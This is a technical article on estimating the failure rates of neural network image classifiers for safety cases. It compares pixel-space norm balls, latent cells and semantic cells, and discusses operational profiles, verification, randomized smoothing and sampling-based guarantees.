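# Choosing cells for neural network reliability assessment: pixel-space norm balls, latent cells and semantic cells

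## What a cell is and what an assessor needs from it

Neural network reliability assessment estimates how often a trained network will give a wrong output in use. For an image classifier, a network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, the estimate is usually the probability that the network will mislabel the next picture it receives. One family of methods calculates this probability by dividing all possible pictures into sets, called cells. The assessor works out how often pictures fall in each cell and how often the network mislabels them, multiplies the two, and adds up the results for all cells. A cell may be a set of pictures with nearly the same pixel values, a region in the space of codes from which another network generates pictures, or a range of real conditions such as lighting and viewing angle.

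A small delivery vehicle might use a camera and a neural network to classify traffic signs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested such a network on a wheeled robot, using five signs: stop, park, cycle, cross and one-way. Before such a vehicle drives among people, its maker may have to write a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case includes a figure for how often the classifier fails.

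The permitted failure rate is based on the harm a failure could do. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft braking system in which a network detects No Entry signs on the airport surface. The safety assessment allows the crew warning to be lost at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces how component failures combine into system failures, then allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. Assuming an average of two signs per flight, this is 2 in 10,000 per sign.

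Checking figures of that size by plain testing takes many labelled pictures. If a classifier fails at rate θ, then the probability of seeing at least one failure in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 labelled pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Cells are meant to let the assessor infer more from the same evidence.

### Failure rate and operational profile

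A classifier's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%. Both results are correct for their test sets, but neither gives the accuracy for Germany, which has roughly four cats to every three dogs. At that ratio, the accuracy is 90.7%.

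The missing ingredient is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Write p(x) for the probability that picture x comes next, and let e(x) equal 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate per input is then

λ = Σ p(x) e(x), summed over all possible pictures x.

Pai defines a learnt model's probability of failure this way. Dong and colleagues replace the sum with an integral and abbreviate the probability as pmi, for probability of misclassification per random input. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same picture, so the randomness in λ comes entirely from which pictures arrive.

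The statistics usually assume that successive inputs are independent, but successive video frames are not. A camera passing one sign takes dozens of nearly identical pictures, and a network that misreads one of them will probably misread the next. The long-run frequency λ still means the same thing, but 1,000 frames of one sign are much weaker evidence than one frame from each of 1,000 signs. A safety case also needs a stated unit for its failure rate. The airport system in Pai, for example, gathers 12 images into a window and confirms a sign only after a set number of detections, so its failure rate per image differs from its failure rate per sign.

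### The weighted sum

Now divide the inputs into m cells so that every input lies in exactly one of them. Let Pᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the failure rate among the inputs that do. Then

λ = P₁λ₁ + P₂λ₂ + … + Pₘλₘ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle's maker uses three cells:

| Cell | Probability of the cell | Failure rate within it | Contribution |
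|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Rain by day | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Night | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| All inputs | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The classifier fails on 1.32% of inputs. Night pictures make up 5% of inputs but about three quarters of the failures. Removing every error in dry daylight would lower the overall failure rate only to 1.25%, while halving the failure rate at night would lower it to 0.82%.

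An assessor needs to estimate the weights as carefully as the failure rates. If the vehicle does twice as much night driving as its maker thought, and the extra 0.05 of weight comes from dry daylight, the total rises to 0.0232. An assessor who took an unweighted average of the three rates would report 0.0703, more than five times the total under the original weights. Dong and colleagues compute both averages and note that they agree when the operational profile is flat.

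Software engineers had most of these ideas long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) described the operational profile as a program's inputs with their relative frequencies, and advised testers to select test cases in proportion to those frequencies. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) set out a systematic way to determine a profile. Partition testing divided a program's inputs into classes and tried a few inputs from each. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990), following earlier work by Duran and Ntafos, calculated a program's overall failure rate from the probability and failure rate of each class. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combined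 operational profiles and partition testing with robustness evaluation, the study of whether small changes to an input alter a network's output. It tested the combined method on two-dimensional points and on standard image sets.

Older studies also found that partitioning the inputs can bring little benefit. In the case that Duran and Ntafos examined, 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 tests placed one to a class. Hamlet and Taylor varied the set-up in many ways and found a clear advantage for partitioning only where the classes singled out regions in which failures were likely. They measured the chance of finding any failure rather than estimating a failure rate, but for either purpose, drawing boundaries adds no information. Cells help only if the assessor can bring something into them that random testing lacks. For Zhao and colleagues, that something is easier labelling.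 If every picture in a small cell shares one correct label, labelling one picture gives the right answer for thousands of test cases around it.

### Why every exact partition gives the same total

Each mislabelled picture lies in exactly one cell, so the probability of an error is the sum over all cells of Pᵢλᵢ, the probability that a picture falls in cell i and the classifier gets it wrong. This follows from the law of total probability and holds wherever the cell boundaries are drawn.

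Any two partitions give the same overall failure probability. For instance, we can split the night cell into lit streets, with probability 0.04 and failure rate 0.05, and unlit roads, with probability 0.01 and failure rate 0.8. These contribute 0.002 and 0.008, which add up to the 0.0100 that night contributed before. We can also ignore weather and light and sort the pictures by how large the sign appears. If small signs have probability 0.30 and failure rate 0.037, and large signs have probability 0.70 and failure rate 0.003, the total is again 0.0111 + 0.0021 = 0.0132. The totals must agree because intersecting the cells of two partitions divides both into the same smaller pieces, and each partition's total is the sum of the contributions from those pieces.

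The coarsest partition is a single cell that holds every input, which amounts to ordinary testing on operational data. The finest gives every picture its own cell, and every λᵢ is then 0 or 1. Hamlet and Taylor call a class homogeneous if the program either always succeeds or always fails on it. They show that having a perfectly homogeneous partition amounts to a proof of correctness, so testers cannot expect to start with one. Practical partitions fall between the coarsest and the finest. The choice among them affects which probabilities the assessor has to estimate and what the assessor can hope to prove, but not the true failure rate.

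### Evidence inside a cell

A classifier is robust on a cell if its output stays the same across the cell, whether or not that output is correct. A sign classifier that labels every picture "stop" is perfectly robust, but if the five signs are equally common, it fails 80% of the time. Astuteness is robustness to the correct label, measured as the share of a cell that the classifier labels correctly, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. The failure rate within a cell is one minus its astuteness.

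An assessor can estimate astuteness by sampling. If 300 independent pictures from a cell produce no error, the failure rate there is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The alternative is verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a set. Unlike sampling, a proof that the classifier labels every input in a cell correctly shows that λᵢ is exactly zero, regardless of how operational inputs are distributed within the cell.

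Dong and colleagues remark that the region a verifier can prove safe is normally smaller than their cells, and suggest counting only the proved proportion of a cell as safe. If 90% of a cell's volume is proved safe, the assessor would enter a failure rate of 0.1 for that cell. But the proved share of the volume equals the share of probability it holds only if inputs are spread evenly through the cell.

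### When inputs are not uniform within a cell

Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both assume, when they sample, that inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed. If the inputs met in operation are not, the estimated total depends on where the cell boundaries are drawn.

Suppose lit streets fill half of the night cell's range of brightness values and unlit roads the other half, but 80% of the night pictures come from lit streets. The true night failure rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. Sampling evenly over brightness gives each half the same weight, so the estimate for the cell is 0.425 and the estimated total is about 0.024 instead of the true 0.0132. Even sampling can also underestimate the failure rate, which is more dangerous. If the vehicle did 80% of its night driving on unlit roads, the true total would be 0.0357, but the estimate would still be 0.024. An assessor could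 avoid both errors by splitting the cell where the street lights end, provided that the failure rate hardly varies within each half.

If uᵢ is the failure rate under uniform sampling within cell i, the error in the total is the sum of Pᵢ(uᵢ − λᵢ). This error is zero if operational inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell or if each cell is homogeneous. Otherwise, the gap between uᵢ and λᵢ can be as large as the total variation distance between the uniform and operational distributions within the cell, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs.

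Zhao and colleagues conjecture that inputs are usually distributed uniformly within a small cell, because very similar inputs differ only by noise. They add that this may not always hold, that natural changes such as lighting have their own distributions, and that a safety case has to justify the assumption. Their caution seems right, because sampling uniformly around a picture adds independent noise to every pixel, whereas a passing shadow darkens a whole patch at once. Hamlet and Taylor's remedy for skewed classes was to subdivide them further. This works well along a single axis of brightness, but a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 axes, and halving a cell along each of them produces 2 to the power 196,608 new cells.

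### Pixel, latent and semantic cells

A pixel cell groups pictures by the distance between their pixel values. It is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a centre. The L-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any one pixel value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. For example, a 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by 0.01 moves the picture 0.01 in L-infinity and 0.55 in L2, while changing a single value by 0.5 moves it 0.5 in both. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 centred on the original picture therefore contains the brightened picture but not the one with a single changed value, while an L2 ball of radius 0.52 contains only the latter.

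A latent cell groups images by the codes that produce them. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the latent space is the space of all such codes. An autoencoder compresses an image to a code and then rebuilds the image from it, and its generator is called the decoder. For a simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed images of 196,608 values to codes of 8 numbers. A region of an 8-dimensional space is far easier to fill with data than a region of pixel space, but it represents only the images that the generator makes from it.

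Semantic cells are defined by factors that people can name. These can be continuous ranges, such as a viewing angle between 0 and 20 degrees, or discrete operating conditions, such as night or rain. They come naturally from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Pai treats the ODD as the description of the model's input space and regards a careful account of the input probabilities as a key part of defining it. Wiesbrock attaches a probability distribution directly to a partition of the ODD. *CUBICS* (2026) also uses semantic cells. It simulates a perception component over 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations that differ in features such as rain, wind and time of day. It then uses a weighted sum to combine a guarantee about the component in each situation with beliefs about how often that situation occurs.

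### Requirements on a cell

For the weighted sum to support a figure in a safety case, the cells have to meet six conditions.

1. The cells cover all operational inputs without overlap. If "rain" and "night" are both cells, rainy nights count twice. L-infinity balls are cubes and can tile a space, but equal L2 balls always leave gaps or overlap. Pictures that a generator cannot make lie in no latent cell at all. An assessor can put whatever is left over into a remainder cell and assume the worst about it. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for large problems: evaluate the most probable cells until they hold, say, 99% of the profile, and set the failure rate of the rest to 1. That adds up to 0.01 to the result, which is most of what the sign classifier's total came to.

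2. The assessor knows the correct label throughout the cell. In a night cell full of different signs, each sampled picture has to carry its own label. In a small norm ball, one label has to serve for every picture, and the usual justification is r-separation, the assumption that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2r apart. Two pictures in a ball of radius less than r are less than 2r from each other, so under that assumption they must share a label.

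3. The assessor can estimate the cell's probability. This takes operational data but no labels, and Zhao and colleagues list records from earlier applications, simulations and expert scaling as sources. Training sets are poor substitutes, since developers tend to balance them across classes. With 10,000 independent operational pictures, an assessor can pin a cell of probability 0.05 down to within about 0.004 either way. A cell of probability one in a million will most likely contain none of the 10,000, and its estimate then rests on whatever smoothing method fills in the blank.

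4. The assessor can prove or sample the cell's failure rate. Verification needs a set with a mathematical description, such as a norm ball or a box of latent codes. No formula marks off the pictures taken in rain, so for a cell like that the assessor has to collect pictures or simulate them.

5. The variation inside the cell is variation that operation produces. A proof over speckled copies of one picture remains valid even if no camera ever takes them, but it then covers almost none of the operational profile. The picture with a raindrop on the lens lies in some other cell, about which the assessor may have no evidence.

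6. The assessor can tell which cell a new input belongs to. Without this nobody can count how often operation visits a cell, or notice that the profile has shifted since the assessment. For a norm ball it takes a distance calculation. For a latent cell it takes an encoder, because a generator runs from code to image and not back. For a semantic cell it takes a sensor, a log entry or a person looking at the picture, and any of them can be wrong. If the vehicle's log files 2% of the dry-daylight pictures under night, the apparent probability of night grows from 0.05 to 0.064, and the estimated failure rate of the sign classifier goes from 0.0132 to 0.0160 though its behaviour has not changed.

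## Building cells as norm balls in pixel space

The easiest cells to build are squares on a grid. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues first try their method on inputs of only two numbers, so that a grid can cover every possible input. The data come from Siemens's 2021 student competition. Each input is a point in the unit square labelled red or green, a much simplified version of telling a red traffic light from a green one. Entrants trained a classifier on labelled points and had to give an upper bound on the probability that it would mislabel the next one. Siemens suggested that 1 in 1,000 or lower could be enough for safety-related applications, and that safety-critical ones would need much lower figures.

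### Choosing the cell size

Every point in a cell should have the same correct label, so a cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between a red point and a green one. Dong and colleagues estimated r as 0.004013 by comparing differently labelled points in the data. They divided each side of the square into 250 lengths of 0.004, which makes 62,500 cells. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate, so no cell contains both a red and a green point from the data. Dong and colleagues call 0.004 the radius of the cell, but in this example it is the full side length.

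This way of estimating r is optimistic, because the shortest distance in a sample can only fall as more points are added. On two further synthetic data sets, the estimate was 0.004392 where the points were sparse and 0.002001 where they were dense. The competition rules also make it doubtful that r exists at all. An assessor picks a region of the square, and points inside it are red and the rest are green. The two classes do not overlap, but the rules require no gap between them. If points can land right up to the region's edge on both sides, the true r is zero, and some cells in any grid have two correct labels. An edge that runs from one side of the square to the other passes through at least 250 cells, or 0.4% of the area, which is not far below the failure rate that the method eventually gives.

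Dong and colleagues advise assessors to keep re-estimating r as labelled data come in, and to redraw the grid if r changes much. This is practical in two dimensions, because halving the side of each cell only quadruples the number of cells.

### Labelling, weighting and sampling the cells

A cell that contains data points takes their label, and Dong and colleagues call it a normal cell. If later data add a point with a different label, the cell becomes a cross-boundary cell, and the assessor gives it a failure rate of 1 without trying to decide its label.

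Many cells contain no data points. A data set of 10,000 points, for instance, can occupy at most 16% of 62,500 cells. For an empty cell, the assessor draws random points, labels them with the classifier, and takes the majority label as correct. This assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

The vote underestimates the failure rate most where the classifier is worst. If the classifier gives the same wrong label to 90% of an empty cell, that label wins the vote and the cell enters the sum with a failure rate of 10%. If it gives that label to the whole cell, the estimated rate is zero. With more than two labels, the vote can be wrong even when the classifier beats random guessing. A digit classifier that is correct on 30% of a cell does much better than the 10% expected from guessing, but if it gives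 the same wrong digit on another 40%, that digit wins. Dong and colleagues suggest having people label cells in regions where the classifier may be this bad, though the assessor has to find those regions first.

The weights come from kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point and averages the bumps to give a probability density at every location. The weight of a cell is the density at its centre multiplied by its area, 0.000016. Dong and colleagues used bumps with a width of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell. Neighbouring cells therefore get almost the same weight, and the estimate blurs any concentration of inputs much narrower than 0.2. Bumps near the edge of the square also extend beyond it. If the data points were spread evenly over the square, about 29% of the estimated probability would fall outside. An assessor should check that the cell weights add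 up to 1, and rescale them if they do not.

The last quantity is the failure rate in each cell. The assessor draws points uniformly from the cell and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. This took 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for the whole grid.

### Results on two-dimensional data

Dong and colleagues report these figures for the competition data and the two synthetic sets:

| Data set | Cells | Test error | Unweighted average of cell failure rates | Weighted failure rate |
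|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Synthetic, sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Synthetic, dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

According to the notes in *ReAsDL*, the published code for the experiments, the classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The procedure uses only a classifier's predictions, so it would run the same way on a neural network. But these failure rates don't indicate how a neural network behaves inside small cells.

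On the competition data, the mislabelled area adds up to about 186 whole cells out of 62,500, which gives the unweighted average of 0.002982. The errors cluster along the boundary between red and green near the middle of the square, where inputs are also densest. The mislabelled area is about 1.64 times as likely to receive an input as an average area of the same size, so the weighted rate is 1.64 times the unweighted one. In the sparse synthetic set, the inputs are spread more evenly and the two rates differ by only 3%.

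The gap between the weighted rate, 0.49%, and the test error, 1.8%, is more worrying. If the test points came from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same probability. Dong and colleagues point out that the classifier is robust and that their method relies largely on robustness evidence. This may be why their figure is lower, but it is no reason to think the lower figure is right.

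The vote in empty cells probably accounts for much of the difference. The classifier mislabelled only 0.05% of its training points, so its errors must lie mostly where it had no training data, and there the label treated as correct comes from the classifier's own predictions. The other two data sets fit this explanation, since test error is nearly ten times the weighted rate on the sparse one and 1.5 times on the dense one. An assessor with only these numbers would be safer reporting 1.8%.

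Dong and colleagues give 0.004899 as a 97.5% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for the competition data, but this does not match the variance they list. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. The listed variance of 0.000004 implies a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound at 0.0088. The published bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

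The formula also assumes that the errors in all the cells are independent, which the paper concedes is hard to justify. Neighbouring cells get their weights from the same data points, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. In the extreme case where all 62,500 errors rise and fall together, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times larger.

### Why the grid fails for images

When the inputs are pictures, a grid has too many cells to be practical. MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, uses 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each picture is a point in a 784-dimensional cube. Dong and colleagues estimate r for MNIST at 0.369 and choose a cell size of 0.3. If 0.3 is the side of a cell, as in the two-dimensional example, the grid has about (1/0.3)⁷⁸⁴, or 10⁴¹⁰, cells. If 0.3 is half the side, which is what radius normally means, the grid still has about 10¹⁷⁴ cells. CIFAR-10,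 a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per picture and an estimated r of 0.106. A grid of cells with side 0.1 would have 10³⁰⁷² cells.

Nearly all of these cells contain no plausible image. Choosing a cell at random amounts to choosing the brightness of every pixel independently, and the result looks like television static. Static has no correct digit, so the vote that labels an empty cell is meaningless. Computing the weights as in the two-dimensional case, by multiplying density by volume, also fails in standard double-precision arithmetic. An MNIST cell with a side of 0.3 has a volume of about 10⁻⁴¹⁰, which is smaller than the smallest positive number a computer can represent in that format, so every cell would get a weight of zero.

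For images, Dong and colleagues therefore give up the grid and place balls only around pictures that they have collected and reconstructed, then test a random sample of these balls. The balls can overlap and do not cover all possible inputs. A picture that arrives in operation may lie in none of them, so the assessor needs a separate argument that the classifier does as well on such pictures as inside the balls.

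The labels of these balls still depend on r-separation. But the estimate of r covers only the images in the data set, so it cannot rule out other images whose label changes within a small distance.

### Cubes and L2 balls

Besides tiling the space, L-infinity cubes suit verification tools, since a cube is just a lower and an upper limit for each pixel value. The gaps that L2 balls leave take up nearly everything in high dimensions. The largest L2 ball that fits inside a cube in d dimensions fills this share of it:

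π^(d/2) / (2^d Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ(d/2 + 1) equals the factorial of d/2 when d is even. The share is 79% in 2 dimensions, 0.25% in 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ in 100. For an MNIST picture it is about 10⁻⁸⁸⁹.

This happens because the corners of a cube move away from its centre as dimensions are added. In d dimensions, a corner is √d times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, or 28 times as far for MNIST. Nearly all of the cube's volume lies towards the corners, outside the L2 ball. A proof that a classifier is correct throughout the L2 ball therefore covers almost none of the volume of the cubic cell around it.

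A larger L2 ball covers more of the cell, but it must be much larger to cover most of it. In a CIFAR-10 cell where each value can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, almost all of the volume lies at an L2 distance between 3.1 and 3.3 from the centre, so a ball of radius 3 would still miss nearly all of it.

### Proving that a ball is safe

To prove that a classifier is correct throughout a ball, a verifier shows that the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, is positive everywhere in the ball. The verifier cannot try every input, so it calculates a lower bound on the margin from the limits on the inputs, one layer of the network at a time.

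A toy network with one input x, between −1 and 1, shows how this works. Its two units are ReLUs, the most common kind in image networks, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The first unit outputs a, the larger of x and 0, the second outputs b, the larger of −x and 0, and the margin is 1.5 − a − b. For any x, at most one of a and b is above zero, and neither exceeds 1, so the margin never falls below 0.5. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit allows a and b to both be 1 at the same time. Its lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.5, and it cannot prove that the margin stays positive.

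Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the input. Over this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, which proves that a + b is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5.

In larger networks, linear bounds are often still too loose, so the verifier uses branching. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit on and one with it off, and bounds each separately. In the toy network, a is zero when x is negative and b is zero when x is positive, so even the crude ranges give a margin of at least 0.5 in both cases. But splitting on n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

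Combining linear bounds with branching has proved very effective. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an annual contest that ranked seven tools on 16 regular sets of problems and scored 9 more sets in a separate track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and then branches. NeuralSAT, which adapts methods from logical satisfiability solvers, came second, and PyRAT, which tracks sets of possible values through the network, came third. Several tools also attempted problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next contest for July 2026 in Lisbon.

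Time still limits how many balls an assessor can check. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the time limits for one set of problems could total at most six hours, which allows 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, an assessor could check 1,000 balls in 60 hours on one machine, but checking 62,500 would take 156 days.

The assessor has to turn the outcome of each attempt into a failure rate for the cell. A proof sets the rate to zero. A counterexample shows that the rate is above zero but not by how much, since the classifier may fail on a tiny fraction of the ball or on most of it. A timeout gives no information about the rate, so the assessor has to sample the cell or assume a rate of 1.

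Even a claimed proof can be wrong, because verifiers are complicated programs. The contest awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim of failure only if the tool produced a valid counterexample. Under this rule, a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Giving a cell credit for the share of its volume covered by a proof, as Dong and colleagues suggest, helps very little in high dimensions. The conservative failure rate for such a cell is the proportion left uncovered, although their text gives the proportion covered. In two dimensions, a proved square with 90% of the cell's side covers 81% of its area. In 784 dimensions, a proved cube with 90% of the side covers about 10⁻³⁶ of the volume, so the assessor would have to assign the cell a failure rate of almost 1. Even a cube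 with 99.9% of the side covers only 46% of the volume.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can handle much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen and colleagues introduced it for classifiers in 2019. The method makes many noisy copies of a picture by adding random noise to every pixel, and the classifier labels each copy. The most common label becomes the output of a new "smoothed" classifier.

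Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a share of at least p, which is more than half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Moving the picture by a distance δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ/σ standard deviations. In the worst case this reduces the share of the top label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which stays above one half until δ reaches R.

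If σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, the certified radius is 1.16. Collecting more copies increases it only a little. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the assessor can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993. The radius is then 1.9, well short of the 3.1 to 3.3 where the volume of the CIFAR-10 cell lies. More noise would give a larger radius, but only if the classifier could still recognise the pictures.

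The same problem arises with larger photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at an L2 radius of 0.5. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With that many dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 covers about half the volume of a cube in which each value can change by up to 0.0022 in either direction, roughly half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

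The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the delivery vehicle runs the original network, the certificate doesn't bound how often that network fails in the cell. To use the certificate, the maker would have to install the smoothed classifier, which has to label many noisy copies of every camera picture. An assessor can still use the share p to measure how often the original network gives the same answer under Gaussian noise, but p is an estimate from samples.

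### Sampling a ball

Sampling estimates the fraction of a ball that the classifier gets wrong, which a single counterexample doesn't show. But plain sampling needs many inputs when failures are rare. If the classifier fails on one input in a million, an assessor needs about three million samples per cell for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

For images, Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches rare failures in stages. The assessor might draw 1,000 inputs from the ball and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The method then generates new inputs near these, keeps only those whose margins are at least as small, and again selects the lowest tenth. It repeats this until some margins become negative. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by about one tenth, so six stages reach one in a million with thousands of inputs per ball rather than millions.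 The calculation took 0.43 seconds per ball on MNIST and 6.74 on CIFAR-10. Because the method follows falling margins, it can miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by inputs that the classifier labels confidently.

Recent work attaches formal guarantees to samples from networks that are too large to verify. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label every pixel of a picture, as a car might do to separate road from pavement. It uses conformal inference, a statistical method that bounds future values from the ranking of past ones. The assessor draws m inputs from the ball, scores each output by how far it departs from a reference, and takes the ℓ-th smallest score as a threshold.

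The guarantee has two levels. For a given set of samples, the probability that a new input exceeds the threshold is either below a chosen value ε or it is not. The confidence that it is below ε, taken over the random choice of samples, is at least

1 − F(1 − ε),

where F is the cumulative beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. If the threshold is the largest score in the sample, this becomes 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 3,000 samples, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 new inputs will exceed the threshold. If an output at the threshold would still have the correct label, this also bounds the failure rate of the cell.

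Guarantees are also harder to give when a network labels every pixel, because the chances of error at individual pixels can add up. In a picture with a million pixels, a 1 in 10 million chance of error at each pixel allows up to a 1 in 10 chance of an error somewhere. Hashemi and colleagues therefore bound all the outputs together. They fit a convex shape around sampled outputs, then enlarge it by a margin calculated from a second set of samples.

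Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV, which came fifth in the verification contest, includes a sampling-based conformal method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor who receives a positive result from such a tool needs to know which method produced it, because a conformal guarantee, unlike a proof, holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If inputs in operation fall mostly in one corner of the ball, the failure rate there could be far higher than the bound.

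An assessor also has to combine the guarantees for many cells. With 62,500 cells and 95% confidence in each, about 3,000 of the bounds could be false. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the assessor needs about 14,000 samples per cell instead of 3,000, or about 875 million classifier runs in total. If no run produces an error, the assessor can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, whatever the weights of the cells.

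Ordinary testing reaches the same bound if the classifier makes no errors on about 3,000 independent operational inputs, all of which a person has to label. The grid needs a correct label for each of its 62,500 cells, unless the assessor takes the labels from a vote among the classifier's own predictions. On this calculation, the grid saves labels only when the target is below about 1 in 20,000.

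## Checking whether pixel distance follows what an image shows

An assessor who gives a norm ball a single label assumes that pictures with similar pixel values show the same thing. But a ball can leave out pictures that show the same thing as its centre, so that a proof about the ball covers little of what the camera will record. It can also include pictures that show something else, and a classifier that keeps the same label throughout the ball mislabels them.

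### Same content, distant pixels

In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image 0.1 in L-infinity distance and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in L2 distance. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge from 0 to 1, which is an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible. Any L-infinity ball around the original image that includes the shifted image therefore also includes every other possible image.

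An MNIST cell of radius 0.3 includes slightly brightened copies of a digit but not a sharp-edged copy shifted by one pixel, although a camera will produce both. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) makes the same point about slight rotations, which people hardly notice.

L2 distance also depends on how many pixels change, but it can still place a different digit closer to an image than a shifted copy of the same digit. Suppose a 1 is a white bar, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels white and 20 black, an L2 distance of √40, or 6.3. Adding a short bar of 12 white pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, at a distance of only √12, or 3.5. Any L2 ball around the original that includes the shifted 1 therefore also includes the 7.

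### Different content, close pixels

Pixel distance can also fail to follow what a photograph shows. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered an ImageNet picture of a tennis ball in two ways. A nearly imperceptible change had an L2 size of 24.3, while removing the ball, which left a strawberry as the subject, had a size of only 23.2. They acknowledge that the example is ambiguous because the picture contains two objects. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give clearer examples. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same size left both pictures looking unchanged.

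This is possible because the same L2 distance can come from small changes across the whole image or large changes in one place. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.06 gives a distance of about 23. Changing every value by 0.4 in a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, gives about the same distance. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem in any data set with small objects, which would include distant traffic signs.

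For large photographs, though, these distances are far beyond what anyone can certify. The randomized smoothing results on ImageNet used an L2 radius of 0.5, which is too small to replace anything of visible size. The main concern at that radius is how much the ball leaves out. Brightening such a photograph by one level on the usual 256-level scale moves it by 1.5, which already puts it outside the ball.

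With small images, the radii that assessors use come much closer to the distances at which content changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work showing that L-infinity changes of 25/255, or 0.098, can reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Dong and colleagues estimate r at 0.106 for the same data set.

### Label changes inside a certified ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image data set for which classifiers were robust at large radii. For each of 100 random test digits, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits with other labels to find a close match. It then changed each pixel value in the test digit towards the match's value, by at most a fixed L-infinity radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

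Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one. Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

| L-infinity radius | Altered by | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

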